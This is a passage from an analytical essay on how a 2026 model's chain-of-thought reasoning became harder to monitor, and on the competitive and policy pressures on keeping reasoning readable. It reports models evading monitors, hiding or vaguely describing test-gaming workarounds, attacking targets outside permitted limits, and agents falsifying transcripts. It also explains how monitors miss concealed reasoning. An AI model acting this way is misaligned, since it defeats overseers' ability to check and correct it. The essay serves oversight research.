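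OpenAI said its alignment results made it confident enough to release Astra despite the drop in monitorability. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor detects. If, to use invented figures, a monitor detected 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The real effect is probably much smaller, because OpenAI's monitors have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, makes a similar objection to several of OpenAI's alignment results that draw on the model's written reasoning.

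Astra may have behaved well in Apollo's evaluations partly because it identified them as possible tests. In 41.1% of samples, Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What three kinds of monitor could detect

The detailed results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model. OpenAI mostly used the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*. In this set of tests, it did nothing to encourage Astra to hide anything. Sol acted as the monitor, and OpenAI varied what it could see in addition to the prompt:

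| Monitor | What it sees | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | The written reasoning | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Tool use, its results and the final answer | More monitorable |
| Full context | All of the above | Less monitorable at most lengths |

The full-context result matters most in practice because OpenAI's monitors see the full context when Astra is in use. Monitorability in that setting fell even though Astra's actions had become easier to judge. Monitors that can read the reasoning still do much better than monitors that see only actions, so what monitors lost from the reasoning outweighed what they gained from the actions.

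Part of that gain is real, because on two tests Astra's final answers more often mentioned the hint or suggestion that had influenced them. But on a test with a forbidden side task, Astra scored better only because it hid the task less skilfully than Sol. On two other tests, the difference came mostly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. The choice of monitor may also have favoured Sol, which could be best at reading its own style of reasoning.

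### Short, missing and uninformative reasoning

Most of the gap between Astra and Sol under the reasoning-only monitor comes from what Astra left out of its reasoning. Astra's reasoning was shorter than Sol's, was more often empty or nearly empty, and omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. At the medium setting, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, it scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests.

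A model can become harder to monitor overall by writing long reasoning less often, even if it is no harder to monitor at any given length. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor catches 90% of either model's misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 30% when it is almost empty. If Sol writes long reasoning 90% of the time and Astra 60%, the monitor catches 84% of Sol's misbehaviour and 66% of Astra's.

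This is shrinkage, the outcome the loss argument predicts most directly. Astra can write less because it can solve much harder problems in a single forward pass, which is also a limited form of the move into latent reasoning. A developer could probably recover much of the lost monitorability by running Astra at a setting that makes it reason longer, and the extra tokens would be the monitorability tax.

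On two other tests, Astra was still less monitorable than Sol even when both wrote at length. One involved destructive actions, and the other added a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms. The added diagnosis changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent case for them, so reading it would not reveal the diagnosis's influence.

Astra's wording was also vaguer on coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. It often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described its own as a way round the rules. OpenAI saw signs of motivated reasoning in this, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

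Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also read Astra's raw reasoning and reported that it was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. A reader could still generally follow it. AISI had tested only single exchanges, but it had early evidence that the reasoning might become less legible in the later steps of a long task.

Yet Astra's reasoning remained informative on some long tasks. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the limits of the exercise. In a subset of runs where this was more likely, Astra considered those limits in its reasoning every time. Readers could therefore see that it had thought about the limits before crossing them, which they could not tell from its actions alone.

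OpenAI also tested models after giving them a reason to evade monitors. Astra evaded monitors that saw only its reasoning much more often than Sol did. Monitors that also saw its actions did better in most tests.

Concealment failed when a task needed a lot of written reasoning. During software work, OpenAI gave Astra maths problems to solve secretly, each of which took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor with full context always detected this. OpenAI concluded that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that a model can plan without writing. The result supports the 2025 position paper's claim that a hard enough task forces a model to use its text as working memory.

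But the monitor in that test knew it was looking for irrelevant maths, which is easy to recognise. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a forbidden task without revealing it, just as a revolutionary could safely keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read. This seems right, because although the maths test shows that Astra can't hide a long calculation, a harmful plan may consist mostly of steps that would look innocent in any other task.

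### Control over the reasoning

CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning. Overseers want it to be low, because a model that can't keep a particular word out of its reasoning when a user asks probably can't keep a plan out either.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and as the title suggests, these low scores looked like good news at the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

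Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning. The score of Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, dropped by more than a factor of ten as researchers trained it on maths. Since developers were scaling up both reasoning and reinforcement learning, these results suggested that controllability might stay low. The researchers warned that they didn't know why it was low or whether it would remain so.

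Six months later Astra scored far higher. OpenAI compared the models on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI's test gave higher figures, 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas Olmo's had fallen.

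Length matters because a single slip is enough to break most of these instructions. If we roughly assume that a slip is equally likely at every token, Astra's score of 60.9% at 1,000 tokens implies about one slip every 2,000 tokens, compared with one every 550 for Sol and one every 245 for GPT-5.5. Astra would then produce 10,000 tokens without a slip only 0.7% of the time. Real slips aren't this evenly spread, and OpenAI describes Astra following complex instructions over very long reasoning. But AISI found that Astra's control became much weaker over longer stretches.

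Some of the rise in controllability may reflect how little Astra relies on written reasoning. In one example, a user asked a trivia question and told the model to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol wrote about the instruction and reasoned about the question anyway. Astra described sunlight in a quiet room and then gave the right answer, which a model can do only if it doesn't need to work out the answer in writing. OpenAI reports that controllability and the ability to answer without written reasoning have risen together over several generations of models.

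This can't explain every case, because when Astra was asked to alternate capital and small letters, it did so while writing out a real physics calculation that anyone could still read. High controllability is therefore not itself one of the four ways to lose written reasoning, but a highly controllable model can much more easily produce fluent, uninformative text if training ever rewards it.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

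Around 2 September, the day before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, or looped layers. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought the amount of hidden reasoning was probably limited, but feared that OpenAI or others would keep increasing it.

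Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki and Redwood researchers had signed the 2025 position paper on preserving readable reasoning. Some of the alarmed commentators were relieved. Thomas Larsen, of the group behind *AI 2027*, called the low depth "great news" but wanted companies to go no further.

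A factor of two could still be substantial, since it would allow Astra to be up to twice as deep as GPT-4. It is less clear how much this contributed to the fall in monitorability. Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both the architecture and direct pressure on the reasoning. The system card expresses confidence in a narrower claim, that architecture did not cause the change in *controllability*. It does not extend this claim to Astra's greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning, where extra depth would be expected to help most.

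*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't fully explain the decline in monitorability, and calls the unexplained part "dark matter". Based on Astra's general ability, the commentary would have expected the model to solve, without written reasoning, maths problems that take a person five to nine minutes, but AISI had measured about 30 minutes. Nobody seems to have predicted such a large fall in monitorability. Controllability had also begun to rise during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had previously found that it fell.

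The argument has some force, but it depends on knowing what the trend was. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate its score. Whether the rise in controllability breaks from the trend depends on how it is measured. Controllability rose 14 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to Sol and 45 from Sol to Astra, but the odds of compliance rose 11-fold in the first step and only eightfold in the second. By the slip rates calculated above, the second step was again the larger one. Three models are too few to decide which scale is right.

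The commentary also notes that scores fell most on tests where a model might have something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions, sabotage and sensitive health questions, and barely moved on some others. That could mean Astra has learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. However, the sabotage gap mostly disappeared when the two models wrote equally long reasoning, so brevity explains most of the gap in at least that case. Misdeeds that take little thought are also among the first things a more capable model would stop writing about.

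Another possible cause is accidental grading of the reasoning, an error OpenAI had already found in the training of earlier models. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that no significant direct pressure had occurred for Astra, but indirect pressure is much harder to exclude. The commentary also suggests that Astra's pretraining text may have contained many descriptions of AI companies monitoring chains of thought, from which a model could learn that someone reads what it writes.

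What developers can do about the decline depends on its cause. If loops caused it, a company could remove them and lose some performance. But every developer that trains a better model will face the same problem, even without an unusual design, if the cause was general capability. That is OpenAI's explanation, and according to the commentary it is the worse news. It is also closest to the loss argument, because it means that ordinary training can reach a substitute for much written reasoning in small steps.

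### Pachocki's three reasons

Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI had made reading this reasoning its main way of checking how alignment carries over to new situations. Its rule was to reward outcomes and leave the reasoning unsupervised. The company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

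Pachocki's first reason is that this separation has become hard to maintain. Models now reason between tool calls and exchanges with people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which has blurred the boundary between graded and ungraded text. One would expect this indirect pressure to produce reasoning that reads well but leaves out the awkward parts, as Astra's did when a patient's suggestion had swayed it.

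Pachocki's second reason is that models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning, which fits the controllability results. The third is that better pretraining makes models much smarter without any written reasoning. This fits the system card's largest effect, the short and empty reasoning.

Pachocki didn't say how much each factor contributed. He thought the problems were "not necessarily insurmountable" and hoped to combine monitors that read text with others trained on a network's internal numbers. But he expected progress in AI to depend more and more on whether developers could trust their monitoring.

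### Perplexity and the November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published a fuller analysis, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data separately, measuring how each affects two proxies for monitorability: what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes.

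The researchers found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. They acknowledged that both proxies are imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well:

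perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. If the model always assigned that token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity would be 4, the same as a uniform random guess among four tokens, and if it always assigned 0.5, its perplexity would be 2.

It makes sense that lower perplexity and unwritten reasoning go together, because human text often states a result without the working. If a document says "31 + 31 + 28 = 90", a model has one forward pass to add the numbers, and it predicts the 90 better if it can. The same applies to the next move in a printed chess game or the last line of a proof that skips some steps. Pretraining therefore directly rewards a model for computing in a single pass, in tiny increments over trillions of tokens. Gradient descent needs this kind of gradual, directly rewarded path to develop a substitute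 for written reasoning.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing. The post argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across generations can't isolate the cause, because newer models also differ in their data, size and later training. The mechanism is plausible enough, though, that it would be surprising if perplexity played no part.

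The finding about architecture complicates OpenAI's September position. If some design changes help a model do more without writing out its reasoning, recurrent depth may have helped Astra do so, even if it didn't affect controllability. OpenAI's two statements are compatible, but together they don't support the broader claim that architecture had nothing to do with the decline in monitorability.

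The study also does not contradict the March result on reinforcement learning, since it found only that such training *can* increase controllability. Olmo's reinforcement learning covered only maths. A leading model is also trained to follow instructions and use tools, and as it gets better at following instructions in general, it may start to follow instructions about its reasoning too. This is a guess, but it would explain why the effect changed direction.

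The comparison with evolution offered some optimism because developers can start each model afresh from human writing. Model-generated data weakens this reason. If developers train new models on text from older ones, the models' control over their reasoning could build up from one model to the next.

### The UK institute's report

In May AISI described how oversight was likely to erode unless someone intervened. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which brings together its tests of models before release. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

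According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

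These two results match OpenAI's. The first concerns reasoning that the model does without writing it down, and the second concerns its ability to write text that leaves out what matters. AISI is outside the company, so its results make it less likely that the decline came from OpenAI's choice of tests.

AISI also found that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, were better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that checked only their actions. This is a serious problem for oversight, because developers can't rely on monitoring actions to make up for a loss of readable reasoning. But it isn't evidence that readable reasoning is disappearing, since the monitor didn't read any. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

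### What outsiders can't check

Astra's users normally see a summary of its reasoning instead of the original. In AISI's tests on long cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. An outside monitor relying on them would have had little to read, even if the original reasoning was informative. OpenAI has no plans to let customers turn the reasoning off, so researchers testing what Astra can do without it have to use prompts that discourage it from writing it out.

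Even the official testers had limited access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI ran out of time to test how Astra's new abilities affect monitoring on long tasks with tools, where the consequences would be greatest. It made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish indicators and also give third parties access to the reasoning itself.

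Better access to the text still wouldn't reveal reasoning that Astra doesn't write down. An empty chain of thought may mean that the model didn't need to reason, or that it reasoned within a forward pass. Most of the strongest results also measure what Astra can do when asked, so they provide little evidence of how often it hides its reasoning unprompted.

The dispute about cause is even harder to settle from outside OpenAI, which hasn't disclosed how many times Astra's layers loop, how much reinforcement learning it had, or how much of its training data came from other models. To isolate the effect of the loops, OpenAI would have to train two versions of Astra that differ only in looping, and no one else could do that.

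## Whether competing developers would give up readable reasoning

OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater general capability, so such a drop could happen without any developer intending it. But developers also choose designs and training methods deliberately, while competing closely with one another. Whether the last premise of the loss argument holds for companies depends on how much they value legible reasoning, and on whether they can agree to protect it if keeping it would hurt them more than it helps.

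### The argument from competition

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that evolution could eventually remove much of what people value. Play, art and conversation take time and energy, so minds that gave them up might outcompete minds that didn't. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied similar reasoning to companies and armed forces, which may adopt whatever AI systems are most effective because they expect their rivals to do the same. In both arguments, competition can remove something valuable even if no one wants to lose it.

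The usual objection is that people can change what competition rewards. Catalytic converters make cars more expensive and do nothing for the driver, but manufacturers fit them because they can't legally sell cars that pollute too much. Bostrom also thought coordination might solve the problem, though it would have to be global. Coordination also needs enforcement. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

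### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable or switch to a cheaper design that nobody can read. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first:

| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A switches | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If B keeps its reasoning readable, A gets 13 by switching and 10 by staying. If B switches, A gets 8 by switching and 6 by staying. A therefore does better by switching whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both switch and get 8 each, although they would have got 10 each if neither had switched.

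A penalty of 4 on switching reverses this. Switching then yields 9 against a readable rival and 4 against one that has switched, while staying readable yields 10 and 6. Any penalty above 3 is enough to make staying readable better in both cases. With a penalty of 2.5, A would still switch if B stayed readable (10.5 against 10) but would stay readable if B switched (6 against 5.5), so one of them would probably switch and the other wouldn't. An extra commercial benefit of more than 3 from readable reasoning would work as well as a penalty above 3, and it wouldn't need a regulator.

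Real developers face this choice again with every new model, which can help. Suppose each stays readable as long as it believes the other does, and both switch for good once one of them has cheated. A company that switches secretly gains 3 in every period until its rival finds out, then loses 2 in every period after that. Let *d* be how much the company values each period relative to the one before, and *k* the number of periods until discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

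3 × (1 − *d*^*k*) ≤ 2 × *d*^*k*

which means that *d*^*k* has to be at least 0.6. With half-year periods and *d* = 0.7, the agreement survives if the rival finds out after one period (0.7) but not if it takes two (0.49). A company that expects the next model or two to decide the race might have a *d* below 0.6, and then even discovery after one period wouldn't deter it.

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper for policymakers, describe the real situation in similar terms. Everyone might benefit if developers preserved monitorable designs, but each might abandon them for fear of falling behind. Nobody knows whether the real payoffs have this structure, though. To find out, someone would have to measure:

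- how much an unreadable design saves at the same level of performance, on the long tasks that customers pay most for;
- how many customers would move to the cheaper model, and how soon rivals could copy it;
- what the developer would lose when it could no longer read the reasoning;
- what an accident would cost, including the cost to companies that had nothing to do with it.

Even the size of the efficiency gain is mostly guesswork. The same team asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied hugely. One member of the team suspected that latent reasoning would win out if the gain exceeded about threefold. Measured gains are far smaller. In *SMELT*, looping half the layers cut training computation by at most 18%, but that is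 a much milder change than replacing written reasoning.

For a company that spends $10 billion a year on running models, a tenfold efficiency gain would save $9 billion, while an 18% reduction would save $1.8 billion. The benefits of readable reasoning might outweigh $1.8 billion, but it is hard to see how they could outweigh $9 billion.

### What readable reasoning earns a developer

When a model gets a customer's task wrong, engineers can look through its reasoning for the step where it went astray. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) puts mistakes first in its list of things to watch for. Debugging requires accurate text, since a plausible but false account would lead engineers to the wrong fault, and they would often notice because their fix wouldn't work. This gives developers one of the better commercial reasons to keep the text informative. It is less useful against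 misconduct, because text can remain a good guide to ordinary mistakes after training has taught a model to leave out its intentions.

Readable reasoning also helps developers catch reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training by exploiting flaws in the task. Developers have a commercial reason to catch it early, because a coding model that has learned to fool its tests is a worse product. This too requires the text to reflect the model's reasoning accurately, but a developer may not notice when it stops doing so. A company with a release date to meet will be tempted to read fewer alarms as less cheating.

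After the break-in at Hugging Face, security is probably the benefit that executives find easiest to appreciate. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research also relied on the text when they investigated at OpenAI for six days, mainly using about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All of these changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

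Transcripts like these could also matter in court. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and they list other incidents from 2026, including a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department. A company accused of negligence could use accurate records to show what its agents had done and that it had monitored them.

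But accurate records can also help a plaintiff. OpenAI's estimate is good evidence that monitoring works, but it could also be used to argue that the company should have known a day earlier. A company that thought only about its legal defence might prefer reasoning that was plausible and harmless, or no reasoning at all. Courts could change that incentive by holding missing or unreadable records against the company.

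Customer trust depends least on the reasoning's accuracy. Users of the leading models often see only a summary of the reasoning, and few could check it against what the model did. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that OpenAI hid the original reasoning partly because rivals could train cheaper models on it, so showing readable text puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. If companies competed to display the most reassuring reasoning, they would also have a motive to polish it. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend publishing raw reasoning.

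Developers therefore have several commercial reasons to keep some reasoning text, but the market rewards accuracy mainly where errors come to light quickly. As with animal signals, honesty depends on whether the sender would be worse off for misleading, and a company whose customers see only a tidy summary often would not be.

### What experts told the UK institute

For AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature, did their own analysis and interviewed 25 experts from leading developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. They described written reasoning as the most informative signal that monitors had, but said it was under significant pressure. They found more than twenty ways oversight could get worse and concluded that its foundations were likely to erode without effective intervention.

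The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would take over. The interviews therefore don't settle the competition argument, which depends most on that question. The experts were more hopeful about training models to be honest and forthcoming, which many thought could, with enough effort, become a central part of oversight as models came to need written reasoning less. Methods that examine a model's internal numbers were promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

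Taylor and colleagues also warned that, although current systems store memories and communicate with each other in text, later ones might use vectors for both. A company could then keep its models' reasoning in English, and advertise that, while much of the important information passed through a memory that nobody could read.

The number of pathways can overstate the risk. If twenty pathways were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, at least one would occur 88% of the time. But many of the report's pathways share causes, and a weakness in one kind of oversight may do little harm if others still work. The likelihood and severity ratings were also the team's own judgements. Still, the report came out about four months before Astra, whose reasoning then became less informative in several of the ways researchers had feared.

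The report also mentions a non-financial benefit of readable reasoning. Excerpts from a model's reasoning are among the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers that they need to act. This is valuable to the public, but it could give a developer that wants to avoid regulation a reason to prefer less readable reasoning.

### Voluntary norms

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended four norms:

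- Develop monitorability evaluations and publish the results.
- All else equal, prefer not to train reasoning to look nice.
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial computation, until other ways of understanding a model work as well.
- Use monitorability scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architectures.

Companies that followed these norms would give up some performance. The Forum gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

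The main objection is that the norm applies only "all else equal", and in the game above all else isn't equal, because a developer that switches while its rival stays readable raises its payoff by 3. A norm like this can settle close decisions, but it gives a company little reason to accept a large loss. The Forum also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

It is also hard to tell when a company has broken such a norm. The reports that Astra used recurrent depth came about seven months later. But if Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Pachocki said, the model still needs written reasoning for long serial tasks. So OpenAI could reasonably say that it had kept to the norm, and Ryan Greenblatt could reasonably reply that it had taken a step away from it.

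Korbak thinks that most policies in this area involve complicated trade-offs, but sees no significant downside to measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and release. That seems right about measuring, but using the results is harder because a developer that rejects a better model over its monitorability score bears the full monitorability tax. Developers might also learn to do well on the published tests without improving monitorability elsewhere.

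### Verified disclosure

An agreement between rivals lasts longer if each can quickly find out that the other has broken it. A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out what developers would have to reveal. It has three parts:

1. Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification.
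2. They would share evidence about monitorability, and outside experts would check it and run experiments of their own.
3. They would publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they design architectures.

The reports would cover internal models as well as released ones, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including internal models matters because a company might develop an unreadable design for a year before selling it, and dropping the design is easier before the company has built products around it.

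Verification wouldn't require outsiders to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that it might be enough to interview employees and give them a way to alert the verifier to false statements. A company could express its models' depth as a multiple of the depth of some open model, which would reveal fairly little about how it achieved that depth. The expert reviews would take place about every six months, which would bring *k* down to about 1 in the repeated game.

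The main drawback of disclosure is that it could reveal intellectual property, as Redwood acknowledges. Even a single number could help a rival. Disclosure is intended to slow the race, but if a company's depth tripled just before its models improved sharply, every competitor would know to investigate greater depth.

Depth may also be the wrong measure, since Astra's results suggest that it poorly predicts what a model can do without written reasoning. Redwood Research proposes partly addressing this by measuring how much a new method improves a model's abilities without written reasoning relative to its abilities overall. It also warns that AI agents could share stored vectors in ways that would barely increase their depth.

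The four indicators that Davies and Bearman want developers to publish would complement these reports, since they describe the reasoning itself rather than the system that produces it. Some companies are already willing to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices and monitor measurements such as how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. The plan doesn't specifically cover readable reasoning, but the same evaluators could presumably check a claim about architecture.

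No amount of disclosure prevents a company from switching openly. It helps only if rivals, customers or governments respond to what they learn.

### Laws and liability

Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the choice depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefits to society. Suppose readable reasoning is worth 2 to a developer and 5 to everyone else. If the tax is 1, the developer will keep the reasoning readable anyway. If the tax is 4, the developer will give it up and society as a whole will lose 3, so there is a good case for a law. If the tax is 9, it exceeds the total benefit of 7.

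A national government could require monitorable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. Either policy would need a test that companies couldn't easily game and officials able to apply it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments to build the means of verification now, before they know whether they will need a law. The main objection to acting in one country is that developers elsewhere could ignore the rule and gain an advantage. An international agreement would address this, but it would be much harder to reach.

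An agreement that later collapsed could also do harm. A member of the same team worried that companies might then rush to apply huge amounts of computing power to the designs they had avoided, and that capabilities could jump suddenly. This is a serious objection to a short-lived ban, but a weaker one to an agreement that gives researchers enough time to find another way of monitoring such models.

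The European Union has started with reporting. According to TNW, companies following the EU's code of practice submit the evaluations and reports that the 2025 position paper asked for to the AI Office, which oversees the largest models. This takes some paperwork and risks giving sensitive details to a regulator. But the filing alone would not stop a steep decline in monitorability, even if a company reported one. Companies can also decline to sign the code, although they must then show in some other way that they comply with the law behind it.

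Liability could penalize unreadable designs without anyone having to define readable reasoning. If a company had to pay for the damage its agents caused, an unreadable design that made accidents harder to prevent would become more expensive. But the damages would have to be very large. If switching raised the chance of a serious accident by five percentage points, the company would have to owe 60 for each accident to match the penalty of 3 in the game. That is more than four times what it earns by switching alone. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability would probably have to be combined with insurance requirements or direct rules.

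### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Companies could also agree to limit how capable their models become until monitoring improves. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

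*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" and a further decline in the main methods of auditing models at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if the logarithm is natural).

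Eight days later, *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

In the two-developer game, such a limit would stop both companies at the same point. It would also make research on monitoring more valuable, because a successor to CoT monitors would allow everyone to continue. But every leading developer would have to agree to the limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would get "a reality check" on how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every leading developer to agree on how.

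### Problems with the yardstick

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies' models because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and the negative log probabilities of the text's tokens add up to 910 for each model. If one model splits the text into 1,300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 910 / 1,300 = 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,820 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.50, and it appears to be far past a limit of 0.70 that the first has only just reached.

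Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. In this example, dividing by the number of words would be enough, since both models would then score 0.91.

A developer could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thought it would be easy to make a model worse at predicting text while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that doing this deliberately would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Stein-Perlman preferred limits on computing power, partly because companies would keep finding better algorithms under a perplexity limit and could use them all at once if that limit failed.

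The more basic problem is that perplexity describes only the pretrained model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period must then have come from later training and from the shift to reasoning models. (OpenAI changed the way it splits text during those years, which may have distorted the comparison.)

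Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open models to estimate the gap. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, scores on a broad capabilities index rose 52% as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit had led a company to put all its effort into later training.

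Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own pretraining curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers this measurement an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

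### What a limit would do to readable reasoning

A limit on how low perplexity could go would probably slow the shrinkage of written reasoning, because lower perplexity is linked to models doing more without writing. Developers would have to find improvements elsewhere. One obvious option is to let models reason at greater length, which also tends to make them easier to monitor. OpenAI's history is mildly encouraging because, if Mowshowitz reads the chart correctly, its models learned to reason in writing while their pretraining hardly improved.

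More reinforcement learning could work against this, because it can raise controllability and let the language drift. If Kaplan is right that developers would turn to it, models under a limit might write more, but their text might become less informative.

The limit would also not stop companies from adopting latent reasoning. Developers measure perplexity on the base model, so a company could add vector feedback in later training and benefit from it without getting any closer to the limit. A second limit, on opaque serial depth, would make that much harder. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" could cover such a limit, but companies would have to disclose the depth of their models, which OpenAI has so far done only roughly.

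## Whether AI systems that redesign AI would keep it readable

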